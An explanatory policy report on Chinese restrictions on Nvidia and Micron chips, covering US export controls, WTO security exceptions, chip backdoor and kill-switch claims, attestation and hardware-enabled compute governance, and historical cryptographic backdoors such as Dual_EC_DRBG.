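# Import restrictions on foreign AI chips and their consequences for AI governance

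## AI chips, import restrictions and hardware monitoring: the basics

An import restriction on AI chips is any state measure that limits which foreign AI hardware can enter the country, or which hardware its companies and agencies may buy and use there. Since 2025, China has restricted purchases of chips from Nvidia, the American market leader. The United States and some other governments restrict Chinese hardware. Officials defend such measures by citing the risk of hidden access, dependence on a rival, or the needs of domestic chipmakers. The measures also affect AI governance, because many proposals for overseeing AI rely on the chips themselves to track or limit what developers do, and chips cannot be used this way in a country that refuses to buy them.

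### What the chips do and who makes them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. It does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once, whereas an ordinary processor handles a few complicated tasks quickly. This suits neural networks, which consist mostly of large tables of numbers that the computer multiplies together. Only a few companies can make such chips, and they depend on specialized fast memory that is in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

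Training sets the numbers in a model. The system works through a huge body of text or images, measures its errors, adjusts the numbers slightly and repeats. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and must keep exchanging results, so the links between chips matter almost as much as the chips. Inference consists of separate requests, which a company can spread over many small groups of chips, including weaker ones.

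A short formula shows why training needs so many chips, and it will be useful later for comparing Chinese and American hardware:

training time = total operations / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Total operations is the amount of arithmetic in a training run. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second a chip can perform at a given numerical precision. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is often between 0.3 and 0.5 in large runs because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

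The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H200 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% utilisation, one H200 would take almost 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 would take 29 days. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000 H200s by November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

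By the same formula, a developer whose chips run at half the speed of the best ones can compensate by using twice as many or waiting twice as long. In practice the penalty is usually somewhat worse, because utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows and more of the work becomes communication between chips.

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia's main Chinese rival is Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company that designs the Ascend line. In 2020 the United States extended its export controls to any firm that uses American technology to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), so Huawei cannot freely use TSMC. It depends instead on Chinese factories, mainly those of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

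Export controls on chipmaking equipment have kept Chinese factories from moving effectively beyond the "7-nanometre" generation, several steps behind TSMC, but their chip volumes have still grown. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 units of an AI chip said to be comparable to Nvidia's H20, which is weaker than the H200, and at least nine Chinese chipmakers have passed 10,000 units shipped or ordered. The paper also cites a forecast that domestic suppliers will hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026. It is hard to imagine China refusing foreign chips without this domestic supply.

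### US export controls since 2022

An export control limits sales of a country's own technology abroad, whereas an import restriction limits purchases of foreign technology. On October 7, 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, imposed broad controls on advanced chips for China. Nvidia responded with versions that fell just below the limits, such as the A800, whose link to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, recounts that BIS found such chips still gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS closed that gap in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has less computing power but fast memory that suits inference. In 2025 BIS first required a licence for the H20 and then, in August, approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of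 the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the government. The government's share was to be 25%. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the permission into effect on January 15, 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny a licence for such a chip, but it now judges each application case by case. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received, a laboratory in the United States must test samples before export, and the Chinese customer must screen the people who use the chips remotely.

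### The tools of an importing state

A government that wants fewer foreign chips has many ways to get there, and only some of them leave a document behind.

| Tool | How it works | Published and open to challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| Security review | A regulator examines a product's risks and can bar some buyers from using it | The rules and the result are usually public, the evidence often is not |
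| Summons | A regulator calls in the supplier to explain a suspected risk | Sometimes announced, but there is no ruling to appeal |
| Informal guidance | Officials tell companies privately what to avoid | Unpublished; a challenger must first prove that it exists |
| Customs inspection | Officers hold and check shipments at the border | Customs law is public, a quiet order to check harder is not |
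| Purchase approval | A buyer needs official consent for an order or a quota | Public if a licensing law sets it out, otherwise known mainly from press reports |
| Procurement rule | The state sets what public bodies or state-funded projects may buy | Often public, but trade law largely exempts a government's own purchases |
| Tariff | A tax at the border raises the price of the foreign chip | Public and open to challenge |
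| Subsidy tied to domestic chips | A buyer gets money or cheaper inputs only if it uses domestic chips | Public in some cases; open to challenge once the terms are known |

In practice these categories overlap. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) reportedly told telecom operators in 2024 to remove all foreign semiconductors from their networks by 2027, as CSIS noted in its study of localisation. This was informal guidance, but it had the effect of a procurement rule. A summons can also discourage purchases without formally banning them. When the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which conducts the country's cybersecurity reviews, summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, any Chinese company considering an order had reason to hesitate. Purchase approval is the most flexible tool, since officials can loosen or tighten it without changing a rule. James (2026),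 in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described limited deliveries that August under such a system.

### What trade law permits

The main law here is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. It forbids most import bans and quotas and requires a state to treat foreign goods no worse than domestic ones once they are inside the country. Only governments can bring a WTO case, so Nvidia or Huawei would have to persuade a government to bring one.

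A subsidy that depends on buying domestic chips looks vulnerable under WTO rules. On January 30, 2026, a WTO panel ruled against American tax credits that paid a bonus for domestic content, according to the South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026). The panel found that the credits breached the GATT's equal-treatment rule and the separate agreements on investment measures and subsidies, and it rejected an American defence based on public morals. The credits did not concern chips, but a payment for using domestic accelerators would have much the same structure.

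A government restricting AI chips would more likely invoke Article XXI, the national security exception. The text published by the WTO lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to traffic in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or is taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause lets the state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security.

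The military-supply clause fits an exporter that does not want to equip a rival's army. It applies rather badly to an importer, because keeping foreign chips out of commercial data centres does not stop supplies to any military. An importer would probably have to argue that its relations with the supplier's government amount to an emergency.

The United States holds that security questions are political and that each state judges for itself whether the WTO's essential security exception applies, a position that Akin Gump's *The conundrum of the essential security exception* quotes from a case between Ukraine and Russia. WTO panels have rejected this. They give a state wide freedom to choose its measures but check for themselves whether one of the situations listed in the exception exists. The United States lost four attempts to defend its 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs under the exception,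 as CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* recorded. In March 2026 it asked WTO members to adopt an interpretation under which a panel would note that a state had invoked the exception and review nothing, a proposal set out in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026).

This would make it awkward for the United States to challenge China's treatment of Nvidia. It would have to ask a panel to question a security claim after arguing for years that panels may not, and it would be complaining that China refuses goods whose export the United States itself limits. China's position would also be awkward, because it filed a WTO complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, as Jaffe (2026) recounted, and argued there against restrictions that Washington justified on security grounds. For these reasons, and because it is hard to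 prove that unwritten guidance exists, a legal ruling on the Chinese measures seems unlikely to settle much. A state that loses before a panel can also appeal and leave the case in limbo, because the WTO's appeal body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019.

### Backdoors, flaws and off switches

Security is the stated reason for many of these restrictions, but debates about it are often confused because people use "security" to mean several different things.

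A backdoor is a deliberately hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. An accidental vulnerability may give an attacker the same access, but the manufacturer normally repairs it once someone reports it. A management feature is a documented function that helps the operator run the machine, for example by reading its temperature, counting its errors or restarting it remotely. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable the chip remotely. A seller can disclose a kill switch in the contract, but a hidden one is also a backdoor.

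Even specialists use the terms "backdoor" and "kill switch" loosely. The usual historical example of a backdoor is the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency that gave officials a way to read private data. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses it as the model of a bad design. But the US government announced the access arrangement when it introduced the chip in 1993, so its existence was public. CNAS also notes that some chip firms already sell operating licences that let them deactivate certain features remotely, which a buyer might call either an ordinary commercial term or a partial kill switch.

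The differences lie in what the designers intended, what the seller disclosed and who holds control. An inspector cannot tell from a circuit whether an engineer introduced a flaw by mistake or on orders. A search that finds nothing also proves little. Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor, has 80 billion transistors and comes with a large body of software that outsiders cannot fully examine. An accusation of a backdoor is therefore easy to make and very hard to refute, even when it is false.

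Data centre owners can protect themselves against a kill switch that waits for an outside command by cutting their chips off from the internet, so that the command never arrives. This does not help with a chip that needs regular permission to keep working, because isolation would eventually shut it down.

### Signed firmware, attestation and hardware-enabled mechanisms

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Manufacturers sign it by using a secret digital key to attach a code that only that key could have produced. When the chip starts, it checks the code with a matching public key stored on the chip. If someone has altered the firmware, the check fails and the chip does not load it. This protects the owner against hackers, but it also lets the holder of the secret key decide what firmware can run. For an Nvidia chip in Shanghai, that holder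 is Nvidia, an American company subject to American law.

Remote attestation lets someone at a distance make the check. The outsider sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip combines this number with a fingerprint of the software it is running, signs the result with its own secret key and sends it back. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. According to CNAS, Google already uses a broadly similar system to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres. The method can show that a chip runs the manufacturer's approved software but not that the manufacturer is honest, which is an important limit in this dispute.

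A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or attached to a chip that reports or limits where or how the chip is used. Most designs build on signed firmware and attestation. The simplest is location verification, which estimates roughly where a chip is from how fast it answers a signed query. CNAS describes two designs that go further. One restricts fast communication to a set number of chips, so that a buyer can run many small jobs but cannot combine all the chips into one large training cluster. In the formula, this lowers utilisation once the cluster passes a certain size. The other, offline licensing, licenses a chip for a fixed amount of computation. A counter falls as the chip works, and at zero the chip slows or turns off until the owner obtains a new licence.

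Much of this does not exist yet in a form that a government could rely on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. Counting operations on the chip itself, which offline licensing requires, is in the group that still needs research. The added circuitry seems to need little space. In one design, 10,000 security blocks spread across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would then take four more years before enough chips worldwide had the feature.

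Compute monitoring is the broader task of tracking who holds how much AI computing power, where it is and what it is used for. Some of it needs no special chip. Cloud companies know from their billing records which customers use which hardware and for how long. Large training runs draw high, steady power, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. In one test that Ansari reports, software identified AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, though nobody was trying to evade detection. These methods work as well on Huawei chips as on Nvidia chips, but they are less precise than methods that use special chips. For example, electricity use alone is not enough to distinguish an AI model from a climate simulation.

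### The assumption about demand

Most plans to govern AI through hardware assume that states want the chips and will accept conditions on them. CNAS recommended that the Commerce Department list a set of security and governance features and exempt exported chips with those features from new restrictions. BIS had suggested a similar exchange in October 2023, when it asked for technical ways to stop exported chips from training the most worrying models. Plans for verifying an international treaty often rely on the same features. Ansari gives the usual reasons for governing AI through computing power: it is easy to detect, easy to measure, and possible to withhold. However, withholding chips gives leverage only over buyers who want them.

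China's recent conduct does not fit that picture well. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then withheld approval for large-scale imports. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of that generation to China and had no current plans to ship more, AsiaOne reported. The reluctance came from the Chinese state rather than from Chinese companies, whose need for computing power was still growing.

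A further difficulty, which may be harder to solve, is that the features that would let an outsider check or limit a chip closely resemble the ones importing governments say they fear. An exporter sees a signing key held abroad or a licence that can expire as a safeguard, but the country that has to build its data centres on the chip sees it as a kill switch. Adding such features to exported chips could therefore give importing states a better reason to refuse the chips, and every refusal moves more of the world's computing power onto hardware that the people planning these features did not design.

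## China's security cases against Micron and Nvidia

In March 2023, China's internet regulator, the CAC, opened a formal security review of products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, which hold the data that processors work on. It ruled against the products in May and closed part of the Chinese market to them. In July 2025, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain supposed backdoors in its H20 chip, but announced no review or ruling. It published no technical evidence in either case, so anyone judging the accusations has to rely on how the chips work and on the few backdoors found elsewhere.

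### The Micron review

The CAC announced the review on March 31, 2023, in a one-paragraph notice, which DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, translated. The regulator said it wanted to secure the supply chain of critical information infrastructure, guard against hidden product problems and defend national security. It cited two laws but named no product. Critical information infrastructure is the Chinese legal term for computer and data systems in important sectors. Its operators are mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

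Normally, an infrastructure operator that wants to buy a product that could affect national security must file for a cybersecurity review, and officials judge the product for that particular use. They might approve network equipment for a factory but refuse it for the electricity grid. The Micron review instead covered everything the company sold in China, and DigiChina found nothing in the published rules that clearly provided for this. The CAC had improvised before. In 2021, it opened a review of the ride-hailing company DiDi two days after DiDi listed in New York, and only afterwards drafted a rule about foreign listings. DiDi was eventually fined about $1.2 billion.

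The rules also define risk broadly. They cover illegal control of infrastructure, roughly what people call a backdoor, but also the chance that supplies stop for political, diplomatic or trade reasons. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, linked the choice of Micron to the shocks caused by Washington's frequent changes to its export rules. On this reading, Micron could fail the review without any flaw in its chips, because it is bound by American law. That risk is real for a Chinese operator, but it applies to every American supplier, so it does not explain why the CAC picked Micron. Many Chinese commentators described Micron as a lobbyist for US chip restrictions, though DigiChina, which reported this claim, did not vouch for it.

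On May 21 the CAC announced that Micron had failed its security review and that operators of critical information infrastructure should stop buying from the company. The CAC claimed to have found "serious potential network security issues", according to JURIST's *China bans US chip maker from critical infrastructure projects* (2023). It named neither the risks nor the affected products, as South China Morning Post's *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases* noted at the time. The US Commerce Department replied that the claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). China's foreign ministry said the review had followed the law, Fortune (2023) reported. Both statements could be true, since a lawful review can still reach an unfounded result.

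A memory chip is a somewhat unlikely source of a network threat, because it only stores and returns data and has no connection to the outside world. But Micron also sells solid-state drives, each of which contains a small processor running its own firmware. An attacker could in principle use that firmware to copy or corrupt data. Outsiders do not know which products the CAC had in mind, so they cannot tell whether it had found a threat of this kind or was worried only about supply.

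### What the ruling did to Micron's business

China provided more than 10% of Micron's revenue when the review began, according to WilmerHale's *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* (2023). AnandTech's *Micron Expects Impact as China Bans Its Products from 'Critical' Industries* reported that the company expected to lose only part of that, equal to a low to high single-digit percentage of its total revenue. The ruling formally bound only infrastructure operators, so a phone maker could still buy Micron memory.

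Some infrastructure operators removed Micron parts from their supply chains, and companies outside the ruling's scope also became very cautious, according to Geopolitechs. In October 2025, two people briefed on the decision told Reuters that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered. Micron would keep supplying two Chinese customers with large data centre operations abroad, one of them Lenovo, and would still sell to Chinese car and phone companies, according to Reuters' *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025). Micron's *Statement on Data Center Business in China* (2025) acknowledged that the CAC's decision had affected the company's data centre business but did not mention a withdrawal.

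The ruling cost Micron sales in a growing market. Chinese investment in computing data centres grew ninefold in 2024, to 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion), by Reuters' count from government procurement documents. The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix and the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT took much of the business that Micron missed. The ruling therefore moved some orders from an American supplier to Korean ones, and Chinese data centres still relied on foreign memory.

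Reported figures for Micron's revenue from China differ. Chinascope, citing the Chinese news site Guancha, reported that mainland China's share of the company's revenue fell from 14% in 2023 to 12% in 2024 and 7% in 2025. Reuters put the share in the latest business year at 12%, or $3.4 billion. Micron has not left China altogether. In November 2026, Duprey (2026) still treated China as a large exposure in *Micron Has $14.6 Billion in China-Linked Revenue*, though "China-linked" may well include sales outside the mainland.

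### Approved processors for government computers

A government can change what its own offices buy without accusing any supplier. Fortune (2024) reported that in procurement guidelines released on December 26, 2023, China's finance ministry and MIIT told government departments to use "safe and reliable" processors. The state's testing agency published a list of qualifying products the same day. According to Data Center Dynamics, it contained 18 processors and six operating systems. All the processors came from Chinese suppliers, so the list excluded Intel and AMD, the American companies that make most personal computer processors.

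These are ordinary processors, not AI accelerators, but the method matters for what came later. Officials do not have to show that an Intel chip is dangerous, because any chip missing from the list is excluded. Approved products can still contain foreign technology. Some of the listed chips use Intel's x86 design or designs from the British company Arm, and the operating systems derive from Linux, as OODA Loop noted in its summary of the original *Financial Times* report. A local official quoted there called the standards the first clear nationwide instructions for *xinchuang*, the long-running campaign to replace foreign technology in Chinese offices.

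### How the H20 came under suspicion

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China, and while the block was in force, American lawmakers were working on the problem of smuggled chips. On May 5 Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters about a planned bill that would have required tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said the tracking technology was readily available and largely built into Nvidia's products already, and independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Ten days later eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act, which focused on checking where chips are.

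In July the administration let H20 sales resume, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced it in Beijing. American cabinet members had publicly described the H20 as an outdated chip whose sale could slow Huawei's growth, which gave Chinese readers reason to question why they should want it. China's commerce ministry denied that Beijing had asked for the sales. On July 21 the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on its WeChat account that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and it suggested domestic chips for people in sensitive posts. Two days later the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for exploring location checks on advanced chips.

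*Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the CAC summoned Nvidia on July 31 and asked it to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and hand over supporting material. The CAC gave two grounds but did not claim to have examined an H20. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions on exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

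The summons of Nvidia was based on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Each lets officials summon a company over a significant risk, but the relevant articles, which Geopolitechs sets out, apply to those who run networks or process data, a description that fits a chip seller loosely. Another article of the Cybersecurity Law does cover suppliers that fail to fix or report flaws in their products, but the maximum fine for a company is 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Nvidia had earned $17 billion in China in its previous financial year, so its main risk was that the summons might lead to a formal review like Micron's.

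### State media and Nvidia's reply

The next day, headlines around the world reported that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had demanded proof of the chip's safety. The commentary, titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", called for "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* (2025). China Media Project, which studies Chinese official media, traced it to a WeChat account for the paper's commentaries; the newspaper itself never printed it. Meng Fanzhe, an editor on the commentary page, wrote it and presented it in a matching video, signing off as the "Party newspaper commentary guy". Unlike a printed article, which would have represented the leadership's settled view, a chatty online post could frighten Nvidia's customers without committing anyone senior to the accusation. Foreign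 news outlets added to its effect by treating it as if it had the authority of a printed article.

On August 10 an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV went further, saying the H20 was not safe, advanced or environmentally friendly. The article concluded that Chinese consumers could choose not to buy it (Reuters, *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media*, 2025). The complaint about energy use has nothing to do with backdoors and reads more like general advice against the product than the result of a security investigation. Other state media coverage was more careful. *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025) quoted two Chinese industry experts who both spoke of what would happen to Nvidia *if* the accusation proved true.

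Nvidia denied on the day of the summons that its chips gave anyone remote access or control. The following week it published a longer answer in English and Chinese, Reber's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure because whoever steals or discovers the means of using it can disable every chip that has it, including those in hospitals and air-traffic systems. He recalls that researchers found serious flaws in the Clipper chip, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The article treats functions such as remotely wiping a lost phone as different because the owner controls them.

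Nvidia was addressing Washington as much as Beijing, since it wanted Congress to drop the idea of mandatory controls. Nvidia's argument is a good reason not to build a kill switch, but it is weaker evidence that none exists, because governments have built insecure backdoors before, such as the Clipper chip. The argument also barely applies to the milder designs that American researchers have proposed, in which the seller discloses a limit on the chip and the buyer accepts it in the contract.

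According to Reuters, the Chinese authorities had taken no regulatory action over the alleged security risks of Nvidia's chips by October 17, 2025, months after the summons. The CAC does not appear to have published a ruling on the H20 since then, and it has not publicly cleared the chip.

### What tracking or remote shutdown would require

The CAC's evidence does not fully support its suspicion, for two reasons. First, the experts it alluded to, probably those in the Reuters report of May 5, agreed about tracking, but stopping a chip from starting up would be technically harder. Even Foster described that as something to begin discussing with manufacturers. *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025) also connected the Reuters report with the affair. Second, a technology can be ready for use without being in a particular product. If the US government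 had already been able to track Nvidia's chips, Congress would hardly have needed a bill to require it. Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the export control agency had no idea which exported chips to investigate. An intelligence agency might keep such a capability from export control officials, but that is speculation.

Secret tracking is the easier part of the accusation to test, because the chip would have to send something out and the owner of a data centre can record all outgoing traffic. The location checks under discussion in Washington work only if the owner lets the chip answer a query from outside. Many Nvidia data centre chips already support remote attestation, which is presumably what people mean when they call the technology "built in", but the chip cannot send the signed answer out on its own.

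Remote shutdown requires more steps. A command has to reach the chip, and the chip's firmware has to recognise it and check a secret key, since otherwise any hacker who learned the command could use it. Nvidia is well placed for the last two steps because it signs the firmware. Reaching the chip is harder, because an accelerator normally has no internet connection of its own and receives its work through the server's main processor. A reader commenting on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) asked how a chip in this position could receive a remote command at all. The objection is fair, but Nvidia also supplies the driver, the program the server uses to control the accelerator, and sells network cards that handle outside traffic directly. A hostile driver update could disable chips without any secret radio or hidden circuit.

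Servers contain remote controls, which their makers document openly. Nvidia's own management software can limit a chip's power or reset it. Most servers also have a small separate computer called the baseboard management controller, which can switch the machine off remotely even when its main system has crashed. The server maker supplies this controller, and the data centre holds the passwords. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in widely used software for these controllers that let an attacker bypass the login. An accidental flaw like this is probably a more realistic way to disable a Chinese data centre than a hidden function in the H20, and Chinese-made servers can have such flaws too.

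Nvidia's software for dividing one accelerator among several users comes closer to what the CAC described, because it slows down if it cannot obtain a licence from a licence server. But Nvidia documents this, customers can run the licence server on their own premises, and a company that uses whole chips to train models does not need the software.

Cutting a data centre off from the internet would block outside commands and automatic updates. Staff would have to install new drivers by hand and could test them on a few machines first, so even a malicious supplier would struggle to disable everything at once. Isolation would not stop a trigger that was already inside, such as a counter that disables a chip after a certain number of hours. In 2023, Polish researchers reported finding code in trains made by Newag that could lock a train after it had stood long enough at a competitor's repair workshop.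 The code needed no outside command because the train could determine its own position. Newag denied responsibility.

A company that rents computing power to the public cannot isolate its systems completely, because customers must be able to send in their work. But it can put other machines between the customers and the accelerators, and block any connections the accelerators try to initiate. These are ordinary precautions for a large cloud company, and they make it seem unlikely that a working tracker in the H20 would go unnoticed for long. Nobody can rule out a trigger that has never fired, however.

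### Why Nvidia cannot prove that its chips are clean

Nvidia could show Chinese inspectors all its source code, but they would still have to confirm that this code produced the firmware running on the chips, and that the factory had made the chips according to the design they saw. Cutting a chip open destroys it, tells the inspectors about only one sample, and may still miss sabotage. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Georg Becker and colleagues, 2013) showed how to sabotage a circuit by changing only the electrical properties of some of its silicon. The wiring stays the same, so a standard optical comparison with the design does not reveal the change.

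Huawei faced the same difficulty as a Chinese supplier in Britain. In 2010 it opened a centre in England where security-cleared staff examined its telecoms equipment, later under an oversight board led by the British government. In 2019, after the staff had had access to source code for years, the board reported that it could offer only limited assurance. The staff had found many defects, which British officials attributed to poor engineering and not to the Chinese state. The staff also still had trouble confirming that the code they had read matched the code in the equipment. Inspections of foreign suppliers are rarely more cooperative than this one. Nvidia would have found it harder to produce "convincing security proofs" for the H20, and the CAC never published a standard for them.

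### Documented backdoors and an unproven suspicion

China has some historical reason for distrust. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, though never to China's. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it, and for decades they arranged for many of its machines to use encryption that they could break. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 because it suspected such an arrangement, and released him nine months later after the company paid for his freedom. He had not known about the arrangement, which shows that a denial from a company's staff can be sincere and still be wrong. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF published the full story only in 2020.

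Dual_EC_DRBG is a closer match for a modern chip, because it was a backdoor that inspectors could look straight at. It is a method of generating the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA) helped design it, and the US standards agency, NIST, adopted it in 2006. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two public points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. At each step it does two things:

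output = x(*s*Q)

next secret number = x(*s*P)

Here *s*Q means the point Q added to itself *s* times by the curve's rule of addition, and x( ) means the point's horizontal coordinate. The generator then drops a few digits from the output. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. That person can rebuild the point *s*Q from one output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying *s*Q by *d* gives *ds*Q, which equals *s*P, and the horizontal coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next secret number. The person can then predict everything the generator produces from that point on. Finding *d* from P and Q is practically impossible for anyone else.

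Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out in 2007. The whole design was public, but even a complete inspection could show only that a secret *d* might exist, not that anybody had it. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and NIST soon withdrew its support for the generator. The NSA has never acknowledged holding *d*.

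A later breach at Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, supports Nvidia's warning about hackers. Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own value for Q. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's code and replaced that value with another, which probably allowed them to decrypt customers' traffic. They did not need to build a backdoor because the algorithm already contained one. Juniper discovered the change in 2015.

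Both precedents involve reading secrets, which works best when nobody notices. Using a kill switch would reveal it, so an intelligence agency would have strong reason to save it for a war. The absence of any known incident with Nvidia's chips is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

Suspicions can also last for decades without proof. Several widely used US encryption standards rely on curves that the NSA generated from unexplained starting numbers, or seeds, for a standard adopted in 2000. Some cryptographers worried that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it understood. Nobody has publicly shown such a weakness. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for working out where the seeds came from.

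Studying the curves cannot rule out a weakness that only their maker understands, so resolving this kind of doubt requires an account of how the maker generated the numbers, which others can repeat on their own computers. Nvidia cannot publish a similarly short recipe for a chip with tens of billions of transistors and the software around it. The accusation against the H20 remains unproven and, on the available evidence, improbable, but Nvidia has no practical way to disprove it.

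### A ruling and a summons compared

Micron at least received a clear decision. The CAC opened a case under a named procedure, announced a result and said which buyers it bound, so the company could estimate its losses and decide which businesses to keep. Micron could not answer the charge because the CAC had not made it public, but American officials could and did raise the decision with Beijing.

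China accused Nvidia without opening a formal case against it. Under Chinese law a summons is not normally a penalty, and Geopolitechs noted that officials had avoided the words "cybersecurity review". Nvidia had no ruling to contest, and there was no defined group of affected buyers. The effect depended on what Chinese companies thought officials wanted, which the online commentaries helped them infer. Companies soon received clearer signals. On August 12 Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that over several weeks the authorities had sent notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government work. Stricter orders to stop buying Nvidia chips came later.

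The summons had practical advantages for Beijing. Talks with Washington were going fairly well that summer, and the CAC could drop the matter without withdrawing a finding or admitting a mistake. It could also vary the pressure from buyer to buyer. A formal ruling against the H20 would have made that harder, at a time when Chinese companies still wanted the chip and had fewer substitutes for it than for Micron's memory.

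The contrast has limits, because the Micron ruling also worked partly as a signal. Companies it did not bind also avoided Micron, and the loss of trust outlasted any particular order. By 2025 Chinese buyers had seen what happened to a supplier that the CAC called unsafe, so they did not need to wait for a ruling on Nvidia before looking for alternatives.

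## China's customs checks and purchase approvals for Nvidia chips

After the H20 summons of July 2025, Chinese officials restricted Nvidia's chips mostly through private instructions. They discouraged orders, then told companies to stop placing them, sent customs officers to look for the chips, and eventually required permission for each purchase. Beijing has published almost none of this, so outsiders know about it mainly from news reports that rely on unnamed officials and company staff. It therefore matters who reported each step and which agency they named.

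### From discouragement to an order to stop buying

Some of the notices that Bloomberg described on August 12, 2025 asked companies why they wanted Nvidia's H20 when domestic chips existed, and whether they had found security problems in it. The notices did not ban purchases, but companies could guess from the questions that officials preferred them to buy domestic chips. Fortune (2025) noted that the *Financial Times* had reported the same pressure, particularly on companies with government ties. The *Financial Times* attributed the guidance to the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency.

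Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, out of total revenue of $57 billion. In the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress said that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. She did not say how much each mattered, and some buyers may have lost interest in an ageing chip without government prompting.

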